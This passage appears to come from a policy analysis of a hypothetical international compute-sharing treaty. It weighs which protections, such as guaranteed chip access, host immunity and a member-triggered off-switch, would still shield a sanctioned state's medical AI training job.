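| Guaranteed minimum | Holds only if the chips behind it are beyond the host's reach |
| Immunity | Holds in law, but the host can still cut off power or keep staff out |
| Right to leave with chips | Holds for chips at home, while the ban would probably stop a shipment from the host |

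The protections that still work under sanctions are mostly physical. Maravia can run the job within its own borders or move it to a country that has not joined the sanctions. Finding 64 chips should be easy in a pool with several sites. Moving the hospital records may take longer, because Maravia's privacy law would have to allow the transfer and the second country's government might want to see them.

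Immunity protects a project better than the table suggests if the host cares about its reputation. A government that had signed a treaty promising not to interfere would have to break it publicly to block the hospital project's X-ray model, and other members would wonder whether their own work was safe there. It might prefer to leave the project alone and concentrate on Maravia's army. A host that considered the invasion a threat to its own survival would interfere anyway.

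An off-switch could let other states disable even chips that a country stores at home. If 30% of members could trigger it, as in the IOCCR's illustration, the 50 sanctioning states would have more than enough votes to disable Maravia's chips without finding a violation and without the host's help. To protect Maravia, the treaty would have to require evidence of a violation before anyone used the switch, which would cause some delay in responding to a real danger.

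Moving the job abroad would fail if the host were the United States and it threatened the second operator with sanctions, as it threatened SWIFT. The second operator would risk losing its American suppliers and banks for the fees from one small training run, and most operators would quickly refuse. Maravia's best remaining option would be 64 chips of its own, bought before the dispute and outside foreign control.
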